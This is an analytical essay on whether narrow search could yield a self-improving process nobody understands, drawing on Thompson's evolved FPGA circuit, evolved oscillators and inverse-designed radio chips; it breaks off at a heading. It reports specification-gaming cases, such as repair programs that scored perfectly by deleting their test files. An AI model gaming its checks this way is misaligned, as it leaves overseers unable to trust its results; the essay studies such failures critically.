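# Could a narrow system that improves its own design lead to a self-improving process whose workings nobody understands?

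## The argument, and what it means that nobody understands a design

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system designs a more capable successor, which designs a still more capable one, and so on. Writers on AI have discussed it since the middle of the twentieth century. Most of them imagined a machine that was better than people at intellectual work in general, and therefore at building machines.

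A more modest version of the argument begins with a narrow system, one that people build for a single kind of task and score on that task alone. Here the system's task is to produce a better version of itself. It tries changes, measures the results and keeps whatever scores higher. Nobody has to know why a change helped. After enough rounds, the argument goes, the result could be a machine that works and keeps improving itself, but that nobody can explain.

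That conclusion joins two claims that need separate evidence: that a search can produce designs people cannot explain, and that such a search can go on improving itself. A circuit that its makers cannot explain proves only the first claim.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Two more terms make the argument easier to state. The score is the measurement by which a search decides which designs to keep. The improver is the part of a system that proposes or makes changes, as distinct from the design that it changes. The argument then runs:

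1. A search can raise a score without understanding its own changes.
2. Selection on performance alone does not favour designs that people can follow.
3. A better version is also a better improver, so the loop continues.
4. What people fail to understand in one version carries over into later versions.

Conclusion: repeating such a search could yield a self-improving process that works and that nobody can explain.

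The conclusion is only about what could happen, not how fast or how probable it is, so it is weaker than the conclusions of most arguments about runaway AI. It still needs all four premises. Without premise 3, the search might produce one design that nobody understands and then stall. Without premise 2 or premise 4, the process might improve itself for years while people still understood how it worked.

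This four-step form of the argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from works mostly written to argue for something else, and none of them states the whole argument.

The statistician Irving John Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can.

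Good also briefly mentioned machines that people might not understand. Ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He assumed that there would be principles, and that the machine would understand its own work even if people did not. In the argument examined here, the improver may have no principles at all. Good came closer to this idea when discussing the first ultraintelligent machine, whose builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning because a large artificial neural network "will largely take care of it".

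Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, came closest to the full argument. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) lists several ways to wipe out the human species that he considers easier than building a safe AI. One is "Probing around in AI design space to find a few things that work", without necessarily understanding why, and then combining them into a system that improves itself. The list also includes growing computing power, which lets people who probe blindly succeed with less and less technical brilliance. These two items briefly state premises 1 and 3, but Yudkowsky does not show there that the probing would work.

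Yudkowsky (2006) described the same route more carefully in the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. He wrote that AI might arrive through an "accretion of working algorithms" while the researchers have no deep understanding of how the combination works. He compared this with natural selection, which retains chance mutations that help. He worried most about false confidence, because he thought researchers who know they don't understand their system are in less danger than those who expect it to be friendly without good reason.

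Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds that a blind search can meet the criterion its user wrote down in a way the user neither expected nor wanted. The point comes from the book's chapter on tool AI, meaning AI with no aims of its own that people would use like ordinary software.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes software that merely modifies itself, software that improves itself in a weak sense, and software that "gets better at getting better". He puts evolutionary algorithms in the weak class and says they tune a program but are unlikely to turn its overall algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one. He knew of no working example of the third, strong kind in 2015. If he is right about evolutionary search, premise 3 fails for the method that makes premises 1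 and 2 plausible.

### How a search finds what it cannot explain

Evolutionary search repeats three steps: it varies a design, scores the variants and selects which to build on. A toy device with three dials, each running from 0 to 9, shows how little information this requires. The device's 1,000 possible settings form the search space, the set of all designs the search can produce. A meter gives each setting a score of at most 100. The search starts at 4-7-2, which scores 87. It makes four copies, moves one randomly chosen dial on each copy by one step, scores the copies with the meter and builds on the best one. Each round is called a generation.

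| Generation | Starting design | Changed copies and their scores | Design kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-7-2 (87) | 5-7-2 (82), 3-7-2 (90), 4-7-3 (95), 4-8-2 (75) | 4-7-3 |
| 2 | 4-7-3 (95) | 3-7-3 (98), 4-6-3 (99), 4-7-4 (95), 5-7-3 (90) | 4-6-3 |
| 3 | 4-6-3 (99) | 3-6-3 (100), 4-5-3 (99), 4-6-2 (95), 5-6-3 (96) | 3-6-3 |

The search has found a perfect design using thirteen of a possible thousand readings. It never uses the rule behind the meter, which scores dials a, b and c as 100 − (a + b − 9)² − (b − 2c)². A design is perfect when the first two dials add up to 9 and the second is twice the third.

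In the second generation, turning the middle dial down from 7 to 6 raised the score from 95 to 99, but the same change from the setting 2-7-4 would have lowered it from 99 to 95. So a log of the search would record that the change helped, but not the balance between dials that made it help. Premise 1 therefore holds, as was already clear from natural selection on a far larger scale.

The toy also shows why an evolved design may not keep to its target. Five settings score 100: 1-8-4, 3-6-3, 5-4-2, 7-2-1 and 9-0-0. The starting point and chance decided which one the search reached. Suppose the first dial also controls how hot the device runs, and the meter does not measure heat. The five designs would still score the same, but one of them might start a fire. Selection preserves what somebody measured, under the conditions in which they measured it, and everything else can drift. Yudkowsky gives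 directed evolution as his example of self-modification that maintains no fixed target, and this drift explains why it doesn't.

Practical searches usually keep many designs at once and often combine parts of two parent designs. They also work in much larger spaces. Anyone could chart all thousand settings of the dials and find the rule in an afternoon, but a device with a hundred on-off switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, which is far too many to chart.

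Premise 2 needs more care than premise 1. Selecting on performance neither favors nor penalizes clarity. A search would keep a tangled design that scores 91 over a tidy one that scores 90, but it would keep the tidy one if that scored 92. So we need some other reason to expect tangled designs.

Yudkowsky gives the best answer in a remark about engineers. The mathematician H. G. Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately choose from the small part of the search space that they can understand. A search that selects designs only by score is not limited to that part.

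This makes tangles likely in a rich search space, though not certain. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but somebody may still be able to explain a particular one. People can also restrict the search. Yampolskiy mentions evolutionary methods that use a highly modular programming language so that every variant at least runs, and designers could also include readability in the score. Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, and *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) argues that evolutionary methods can contribute a good deal to it. How far premise 2 holds therefore depends partly on how people design the search.

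Most AI systems today come from a different kind of search. An artificial neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Evolving Artificial NNs* describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights, using examples, until the network can do its task. In supervised learning, the training procedure compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error.

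The usual procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, so the changes are less blind than the turns of the dials. But the calculation doesn't show what the weight is for. The finished network is a long list of numbers that anyone can print out, but the list explains very little about how the network works.

### Improving the product and improving the improver

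In the dial example, the improver is a short rule: make four copies, move one dial by one step on each, and keep the best. The device improved over three generations, but the rule stayed the same. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky calls this arrangement "non-recursive optimization", in which one component optimizes another.

A self-improving process, by contrast, is a repeated process in which the improver is among the things improved, so that a changed improver makes the later changes. Adding a fourth dial that sets the size of the steps would move the dial search in that direction. The search would then have the right form, but the meter would still measure the device, so a well-chosen step size would improve the score only later and indirectly, through the designs it helped to find.

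The dials thus show a problem with premise 3. If the score is meant to measure how good a system is at producing better versions of itself, "better" needs a definition. Defining it as "better at producing better versions" never reaches anything a person could measure. In practice people have to choose an outside test, such as the number of programming problems a system solves, and assume that systems that do well on it are also good at improving themselves. This assumption is reasonable for software that edits software, because improving a program is itself programming, but it fails for a radio or an amplifier, which can't tune anything however well it is tuned.

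Creighton (2019), in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, interviewed Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who made a similar distinction. He said that ordinary training makes a system better at its task, but the system cannot fundamentally change its own design, and a dramatic improvement still required people to supply new code and a new training algorithm. Kumar nevertheless found recursive self-improvement plausible, assuming that highly competent agents are possible and that a sequence of local improvements can reach them. He called these assumptions "mostly uncontroversial".

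The assumption about local improvements should be more controversial than that. The dial search succeeded because some single step improved every design it reached. A search that keeps only improvements stops when every small change to the present design makes it worse, even if there are much better designs several changes away.

To support premise 3, Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a pen balanced on its tip. The pen falls faster the further it tilts, and self-improvement would likewise be easier for smarter systems. The analogy fits a generally intelligent machine, but whether it fits a narrow system depends on what "narrow" describes.

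Optimizing for a narrow task can produce broad abilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo was trained only to play Go and could do essentially nothing else, but natural selection, which favours little besides surviving descendants, produced people who prove theorems. Similarly, a system whose only task is to produce a better version of itself might come to need programming, experimental design and some judgement about which results to trust.

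This makes the argument hard to defend. If the system's ability stays narrow, it is hard to see how it could keep improving the improver over a long run. If the ability broadens, premise 3 becomes more believable, but the system starts to resemble the generally intelligent machine of Good's argument, and the claim that a narrow system can do all this becomes much less interesting. The cases worth examining are systems with abilities broad enough to improve an improver but still well short of general intelligence.

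Some apparent self-improvement is of neither kind. Yampolskiy points out that giving a system more memory of the same type makes it faster but no better at improving itself. To count as self-improving, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. He also treats human scientists who build AI with ever better software tools as a limited case, because the scientists themselves do not change.

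### What "nobody understands" can mean

People usually explain a machine by dividing it into parts and saying what each part does, which is called functional decomposition. In a petrol engine, for example, the pump moves the fuel, the spark plug ignites it and the expanding gas pushes the piston. A design is opaque when people can inspect all of it and still cannot say how its parts produce its behaviour. This is the main sense of "nobody understands" here, and people often confuse it with three others.

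"Nobody understands a design" could mean that nobody can predict what it will do. A shepherd can predict a dog's behavior very well with no idea how its brain works, so prediction does not require understanding a system's parts. A prediction can also be useful without being exact. Yudkowsky notes that civil engineers need to say only that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons, and they can say so because they choose the design and leave a safety margin. Prediction is harder in new conditions, because someone who has only watched a device work can vouch for it only in conditions like those they have seen.

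With self-modifying systems, people would have to vouch for changes that no one has yet seen, and Creighton asks how anyone could do so. Kumar hopes to let the parent system do some of the reasoning about its successor's safety, and to have good grounds for trusting that reasoning. No human would then need to understand the successor in advance, though the parent system would.

People may also not know why a change in a design's history helped, even when they can fully explain the finished design. An engineer who works out that 3-6-3 satisfies both balances understands the finished device, but she may not know why the search reached it through 4-6-3. Conversely, a programmer can know exactly why each of a thousand small repairs helped and no longer understand the program as a whole.

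Finally, a design may be merely unread, meaning that people could understand it but no one has examined it. This happens when software writes ordinary, well-commented code faster than its owners can check it. As with an opaque design, nobody can say how the code works. But more staff and time would solve this problem, whereas explaining an opaque design may require methods that do not yet exist.

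In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A process can therefore be opaque to one engineer but not another, and it can become clear over time. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if the knower's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements.

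The conclusion that "nobody can explain it" may mean that nobody has managed to so far or that no human ever could. The two claims are easy to confuse, but a failed attempt at explanation is direct evidence only for the first, which is weaker. Yudkowsky makes a related point using the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term "mind projection fallacy", which here means treating ignorance of a phenomenon as a property of the phenomenon rather than a fact about the ignorant person.

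Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three things a person might know about a computation: the algorithm it carries out, how the code implements that algorithm, and what happened in a particular run on particular hardware with particular data. Engineers who train a neural network know the training algorithm and can read every line of its code, but they usually don't know what algorithm the trained weights carry out. Knowledge of the particular run matters most when a design depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit did.

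The premise that ignorance carries over from one version to the next is the least examined of the four. It has some support from biology. Yudkowsky describes genes that control the layout of an embryo's body and have barely changed since the last common ancestor of people and fruit flies, because so many later genes depend on them. An opaque part of a program could become fixed in the same way once enough other parts relied on it. But Yampolskiy thinks a truly recursive system might replace most of its source code between generations. An opaque part might then soon be gone, and people might or might not understand its replacement.

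Three questions apply to each of the following cases. Was the design opaque, or had no one read it? Did the improver itself improve, or only the things it made? Did anyone explain the design later? If someone did, how long the work took also matters, because if a process produced a new generation every hour, an explanation that took a year would be out of date before it was finished.

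## The evolved circuit that told two tones apart

The standard example of a machine that works although nobody understands it is a small electronic circuit that tells a low tone from a high one. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex in England, evolved it in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit, and by 1999 they could explain most of how it worked. Most retellings leave out this analysis and end with the circuit still baffling.

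### The chip, the task and the search

Unlike most chips, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can be rewired after it leaves the factory, by writing to a memory on the chip. It consists of a grid of small cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, performs a simple logical operation on them (giving a 1 only if both inputs are 1, for instance) and passes the result on. The bits in the memory set which operation each cell performs and where its signals go. Every string of bits therefore defines a circuit, and a computer can replace one circuit with another almost instantly.

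Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) gives the full account of the experiment. He used a pre-release Xilinx chip with 4,096 cells but confined the search to a 10 by 10 corner. Describing that corner takes 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, so the number of possible circuits has 542 digits. None of these circuits could damage the chip, so the search could include any of them.

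The circuit's single input was a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) or 10 kHz. Its single output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or with the resistors and capacitors engineers normally use for timing, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the input lasts 100,000 nanoseconds at the higher frequency and a million at the lower. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the reaction time of its parts. Thompson reports that many people thought it couldn't be done.

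The search started with 50 random strings of bits. Thompson's software loaded each string onto the real chip, tested the circuit and gave it a score. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The software filled the other 49 places with offspring of strings it picked at random, favouring high scorers. It usually combined pieces of two parents, then randomly changed an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring.

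For each test, the equipment fed the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz in random order, and recorded the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, no matter which was higher.

Thompson had to change how he scored circuits before the search could succeed. His earlier attempts failed. In those, he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a digital 0, so a very slight improvement in a bad circuit did not raise its score. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. Without the adjustment, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a score that no nearby variant could beat, and the search got stuck on them.

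The best circuit then developed as follows.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constantly high | Constantly high |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly high | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
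| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low | High |

By generation 1,100 the search had found half of a clean solution, but by generation 1,400 it had replaced it with something messier that scored better. Later the high and low outputs swapped, which did not affect the score. Some rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100. Nothing visibly changed after that, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

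Each test took about five seconds, so testing 5,000 generations of 50 circuits would take a little over two weeks. Thompson says the total was two to three weeks, during which he worked on a different project.

### Loops, unconnected cells and the weather

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops, in which a cell's output travels through other cells and returns to affect the same cell. Digital designers allow such loops only under strict control of timing, usually by a clock, so that every cell settles at a clear 0 or 1 before its inputs change again. Thompson's search did not enforce that rule. Each cell is physically a group of transistors that amplifies voltages, and without the rule it can produce intermediate and fluctuating voltages, so the digital chip was running an analogue circuit.

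To find out which cells mattered, Thompson clamped them, replacing a cell's output with a constant 0 or 1. A program tried this on one cell after another and kept each clamp if the circuit still worked as well as before. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so he completed the search by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He could clamp 68 of the 100 cells at once without making the circuit worse, which left 32 that it needed.

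A few of these 32 cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no path of wires and cells to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. For most of the grey cells, clamping had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay, but clamping one of them severely impaired the circuit even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that the cells might interact through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one component disturbs a neighbour that it doesn't touch.

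The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. At 31.2°C, about the temperature of the chip during the run, it separated the two tones by a wide margin, with steady output for any frequency below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz. Thompson then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, which shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. At 43.0°C the output for the higher tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C the output for the lower tone had a similar error in the other direction. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range that the chip had experienced during evolution.

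Thompson then loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He and Layzell later tried the circuit on a second, supposedly identical chip, where it also performed worse than on the original.

A circuit could depend on anything the tests held constant, and these tests all used the same piece of silicon in the same room. Thompson planned to score every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that no circuit could do well by suiting only one chip or one set of conditions. A circuit that did well on all of them would be more dependable, but not necessarily easier to explain, because it could still rely on some obscure property that all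 the chips shared.

### How Thompson and Layzell explained most of it

Layzell (1998) reported in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that still no one knew precisely how the tone circuit worked, because test equipment can't reach the inside of an FPGA and no practical simulation includes every physical property of the silicon. An earlier circuit of Thompson's, a slow oscillator made of fast gates and evolved entirely in simulation, had been much easier to understand. Analysis showed that it combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slow beat, much as two slightly mistuned guitar strings do.

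Thompson and Layzell published their analysis of the tone circuit in 1999. They accepted from the start that it might not divide into parts with distinct functions, so they didn't insist on finding a function for every part. They asked narrower questions, chiefly whether an engineer could rely on the circuit over long periods, since brief tests can miss rare failures.

They began by treating the 32 cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, then drew the circuit diagram and divided it into three connected parts. The diagram broke the digital rules in several places, so it could not fully describe the circuit, but it led to their first real discovery. In many of the gates, one input could settle the output regardless of the others. Whenever the circuit's input went high, a cascade of these gates cut the feedback loops in the first two parts, and all activity there stopped within 20 nanoseconds.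 The third part, which supplied the output, was a loop that held its value.

Next they tried inputs that the circuit had not received during evolution. A single pulse was enough to set the output, which went high after a short pulse, like the high half of a 10 kHz wave, and low after a long one, like the high half of a 1 kHz wave. The output reached the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and the length of the gaps between pulses made no difference.

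A long pulse lasts 500,000 nanoseconds and a short one 50,000, and the circuit was inactive for practically all of that time. Yet as soon as the pulse ended, the output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. This was very odd, because an inactive circuit should have no way to keep time.

So Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when signals change, and found that it fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, one at a time. The extra wiring sometimes ruined the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and none of these signals changed during a pulse. Glitches too brief to see from outside might still have been circulating, so they built a glitch detector from two spare cells, but they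 detected none.

They also simulated the circuit, trying many different delays and stray electrical effects, and then rebuilt it from separate small chips that copied how the cells are made. Neither version could tell the tones apart. These failures showed that the logic diagram and the rough delays were not enough to reproduce what the circuit did, which also depended on something about the original chip.

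Finally they went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the length of the pulse. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams but differed in such things as where a cell took an input it didn't use, which should have made no difference to a digital circuit.

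Thompson and Layzell could now describe what happens in the final circuit:

1. The input goes high, and the first two parts freeze within 20 nanoseconds. While they are frozen, something in the chip ends up in a state that depends on how long the pulse lasts.
2. The input goes low, which releases the loops in the first part. They begin to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the state that the pulse left behind.
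3. The other two parts convert the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady high or low output.
4. The output loop holds that value until the end of the next pulse.

This account also explained how the grey cells, which seemed to do nothing, affected the circuit. They fine-tuned the delays in the connections from the first part to the other two, and the conversion in the third step depends on those delays being precise. Every grey cell lies on or right beside those connections. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays in their simulation, they got much the same errors as when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip.

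They could not identify the "something" in the first step. They ruled out circulating signals, beats between oscillations, heat from the circuit itself and metastability, a condition in which a digital component hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was parasitic capacitance, the unavoidable tendency of wires and transistors to store a little electric charge. If this charge slowly built up or leaked away during the pulse, the amount stored at the end would depend on the pulse's length. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), still called the mechanism only "possibly parasitic capacitance".

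Despite this gap, Thompson and Layzell could answer their main question. They concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to behave strangely after a long period of normal operation. Every high half of the input wave resets it to the same fixed logical state, so faults have little chance to build up unnoticed.

### The claim that nobody ever understood it

Thompson and Layzell therefore came to understand much of how the tone circuit worked. They knew which cells mattered, what the grey cells did, when the output changed and how the circuit turned an oscillation into a steady answer. They also knew that it responded to single pulses, although the scoring had never required this. They did not know which physical property of the chip stored the length of the pulse, and they said so. This left a central part of the timing mechanism unexplained, but the gap was in their knowledge of the chip's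 physics, and they largely understood the wiring.

The popular story mostly reflects what was known before Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit. The science writer Gary Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, describes Thompson as "unable to pin down" how the chip did its task, which was accurate until the analysis. He also writes that a change of a few degrees stopped Thompson's circuits from working, which is an exaggeration for the tone circuit. Later writers had less excuse, because the analysis had been done. The subtitle of Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says evolved hardware can work "even if humans have no idea how they do it". Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) cites Thompson's circuit as one that a human "cannot fully understand". The word "fully" makes this defensible, but the article doesn't indicate how much Thompson and Layzell had found out.

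Even a paper by specialists, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), retells the experiment without the 1999 analysis. It presents electromagnetic coupling as the established explanation for the unconnected cells' effect on the circuit, although Thompson had offered it as one of two possibilities.

Explaining the circuit took much longer than evolving it. The search ran for two or three weeks, while roughly three years passed between Thompson's first report of the circuit in 1996 and the analysis. Thompson and Layzell surely did other things in those years, so the comparison overstates how much work the analysis took. Still, two specialists needed a range of methods to explain 32 cells, and they did not quite finish. They could not have kept up with a process that produced a new circuit of this kind every few weeks.

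### The oscillator that became a radio

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard to get around the problem of the sealed chip. It was a board of electronic switches into which he could plug ordinary components, so that a computer could connect them in any combination. In the experiment he reported with Jon Bird, the components were ten transistors, and the task was to produce a steady 25 kHz oscillation without the capacitors that normally set the frequency.

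A random network of transistors rarely oscillates, so a score based only on oscillation would have given the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was noise. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, producing a frequency within 1% of the target.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The test lasted two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to pass for an oscillation. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Many of the circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them.

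Other circuits depended on other things in the room. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope Layzell used to observe them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit made it work again whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Jason Lohn, who led a group working on evolved hardware at NASA, told Salon about similar cases in which researchers accidentally ran an experiment with a faulty wire. When they repaired the wire, many of the best circuits failed.

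Bird and Layzell could explain the radio in outline, but they had less success with the ten circuits that oscillated as Layzell wanted. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected did not oscillate. They established that a typical circuit was not using beats, but in 2002 they wrote that it had "proved difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits work". These oscillators are a better example of unexplained evolved circuits than the tone circuit is.

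The radio is a better example of a surprise, and surprising designs are often easy to explain afterwards. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about evolutionary searches from the researchers who ran them. One concerns GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct answers in a set of files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare and gave it and the other candidates full marks.

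In another case, from 1997, Robert Feldt was using a simulation to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store, and the simulation sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or its pilot, and therefore a perfect score.

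In both cases the researchers found the cause by inspecting what the search had produced, and nobody found it mysterious after that. The collection can't show how common such episodes are, because its editors chose the best stories from 90 submissions. They think, though, that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select.

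### Evidence for tangled designs, but not for self-improvement

The hardware experiments are good evidence for premise 2, that selection on performance alone does not favour designs people can follow. Engineers keep to designs they can understand, as Yudkowsky noted, and Thompson describes how. To predict a circuit's behaviour from basic physics, a designer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it at once. Since nobody can do that, engineers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and repeat this at every level. Thompson deliberately removed those restrictions. He was not surprised that the resulting circuit lacked separate modules, because nothing in the search favoured them.

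This effect does not depend on physical quirks. Layzell describes a filter that the computer scientist John Koza and colleagues evolved in simulation to divide sound between the two halves of a loudspeaker. An engineer would design two independent filters, one for each half, but the evolved version had many connections between the two.

The evolved circuit was messy, but Thompson thought a human designer would need considerably more silicon for the same task. He conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. Bird and Layzell say that constraining the search would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but would also rule out the unconventional designs that interested them in the first place.

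None of this supports premise 3, that a better version is also a better improver. The tone circuit changed over 5,000 generations, but the evolutionary algorithm kept the same population size, selection lottery and mutation rate throughout. Once the circuit could tell the tones apart reliably, there was nothing left for the search to improve, and Thompson could see no gain from the last thousand generations.

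People made the improvements to the search itself. Thompson replaced a score that produced no progress with one that rewarded tiny steps forward. Layzell rewarded noise, which got his oscillators started but also allowed a circuit that worked as a radio receiver. The researchers who ran GenProg closed each loophole by rewriting the test or forbidding certain behaviour.

People also made the search faster. Research on such circuits had largely stopped because the makers of later chips did not publish how the configuration bits control the cells. Other programmers then produced open software for one modern chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes how Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan repeated Thompson's experiment on that chip and evolved a new tone discriminator. Their system could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as earlier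 approaches could. They achieved this speedup through their own engineering, without help from any evolved circuit.

Elektor describes a possible further step, in which the testing program runs on the same FPGA and the chip reprograms itself. But moving the program onto the chip would not change how the program improves the circuit, so this would not be a self-improving process either.

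## Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer search

The tone circuit depended on physical details of one chip, and Thompson and Layzell could not reproduce those details in simulation. Two recent searches, one for metal structures on radio chips and one for gravitational-wave detectors, produced designs that computers can simulate well, but the researchers still found some of the designs hard to understand.

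### How inverse design draws a radio chip

A wireless chip combines transistor circuits with flat metal shapes that carry radio signals. Some of these shapes are antennas, and others filter a signal or split it between two paths. At very high frequencies, the exact shape of the metal largely determines what happens to the signal.

Engineers usually start from a template layout whose behaviour they already know and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from a group at Princeton University, describes this adjustment as slow and dependent on expert experience. In inverse design, the engineer instead specifies the behaviour, and a program looks for a shape that produces it. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras later reported a general version of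 this method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024.

The method divides the metal layer into a grid of small squares, each either metal or bare. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, note that such a surface can take almost any antenna shape. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares has about 10⁷⁷ possible patterns. A simulator can calculate how any one of them will behave from the laws of electromagnetism, but it is too slow to guide a search that tests huge numbers of patterns. The work therefore goes in stages:

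1. The researchers simulate many sample patterns and train a neural network on the results, until it can predict the behaviour of new patterns. Its predictions include how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others.
2. The engineer specifies the behaviour the structure should have.
3. An evolutionary algorithm proposes patterns, the network predicts what each would do, and the algorithm builds on those closest to the target.
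4. The researchers check the best pattern in the slow simulator, then have the chip made and measure it.

A network that stands in for a slower simulator is called a surrogate. Surrogates are common in radio engineering, and *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a systematic review from 2026, finds that they are mostly used for optimization. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* points out that many earlier surrogates covered only variations on a template. Dropping the template gives the search far more freedom but makes an accurate network harder to train.

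The Princeton group had a handful of its designs made, including antennas and filters, and measurements confirmed that the chips worked. The measurements matter because the search scored patterns by the network's predictions. It could have found patterns that scored well only because those predictions were wrong, much as GenProg's candidate programs exploited a flaw in their test.

### Where "humans cannot understand them" came from

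The Engineer quotes Sengupta as saying of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Live Science used the first half of that sentence in its headline, *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*.

Some of the coverage went further. Futurism reported that the researchers were not entirely sure how the chips worked, and ZME Science that no one really knew why they worked so well. Live Science said it was unclear how the designs "were produced", which is wrong, because the researchers wrote the search program and can describe every stage of it. They can also calculate what a finished structure does to a signal, but they may not be able to say what a particular notch in the metal is for, as an engineer could for a design based on a template.

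In their technical papers, the group use the milder word "non-intuitive". Sengupta also didn't say in that remark whether anyone had spent months trying to explain one of the layouts, as Thompson and Layzell did with the tone circuit. Without such an attempt, we can't tell whether the layouts are opaque or just haven't been studied closely.

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (August 2025) announced a $10 million government-industry project, led by Sengupta, to automate the design of wireless chips. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that inverse-designed devices still perform well despite small manufacturing variations, whereas Thompson's circuit performed worse on a supposedly identical chip.

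### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

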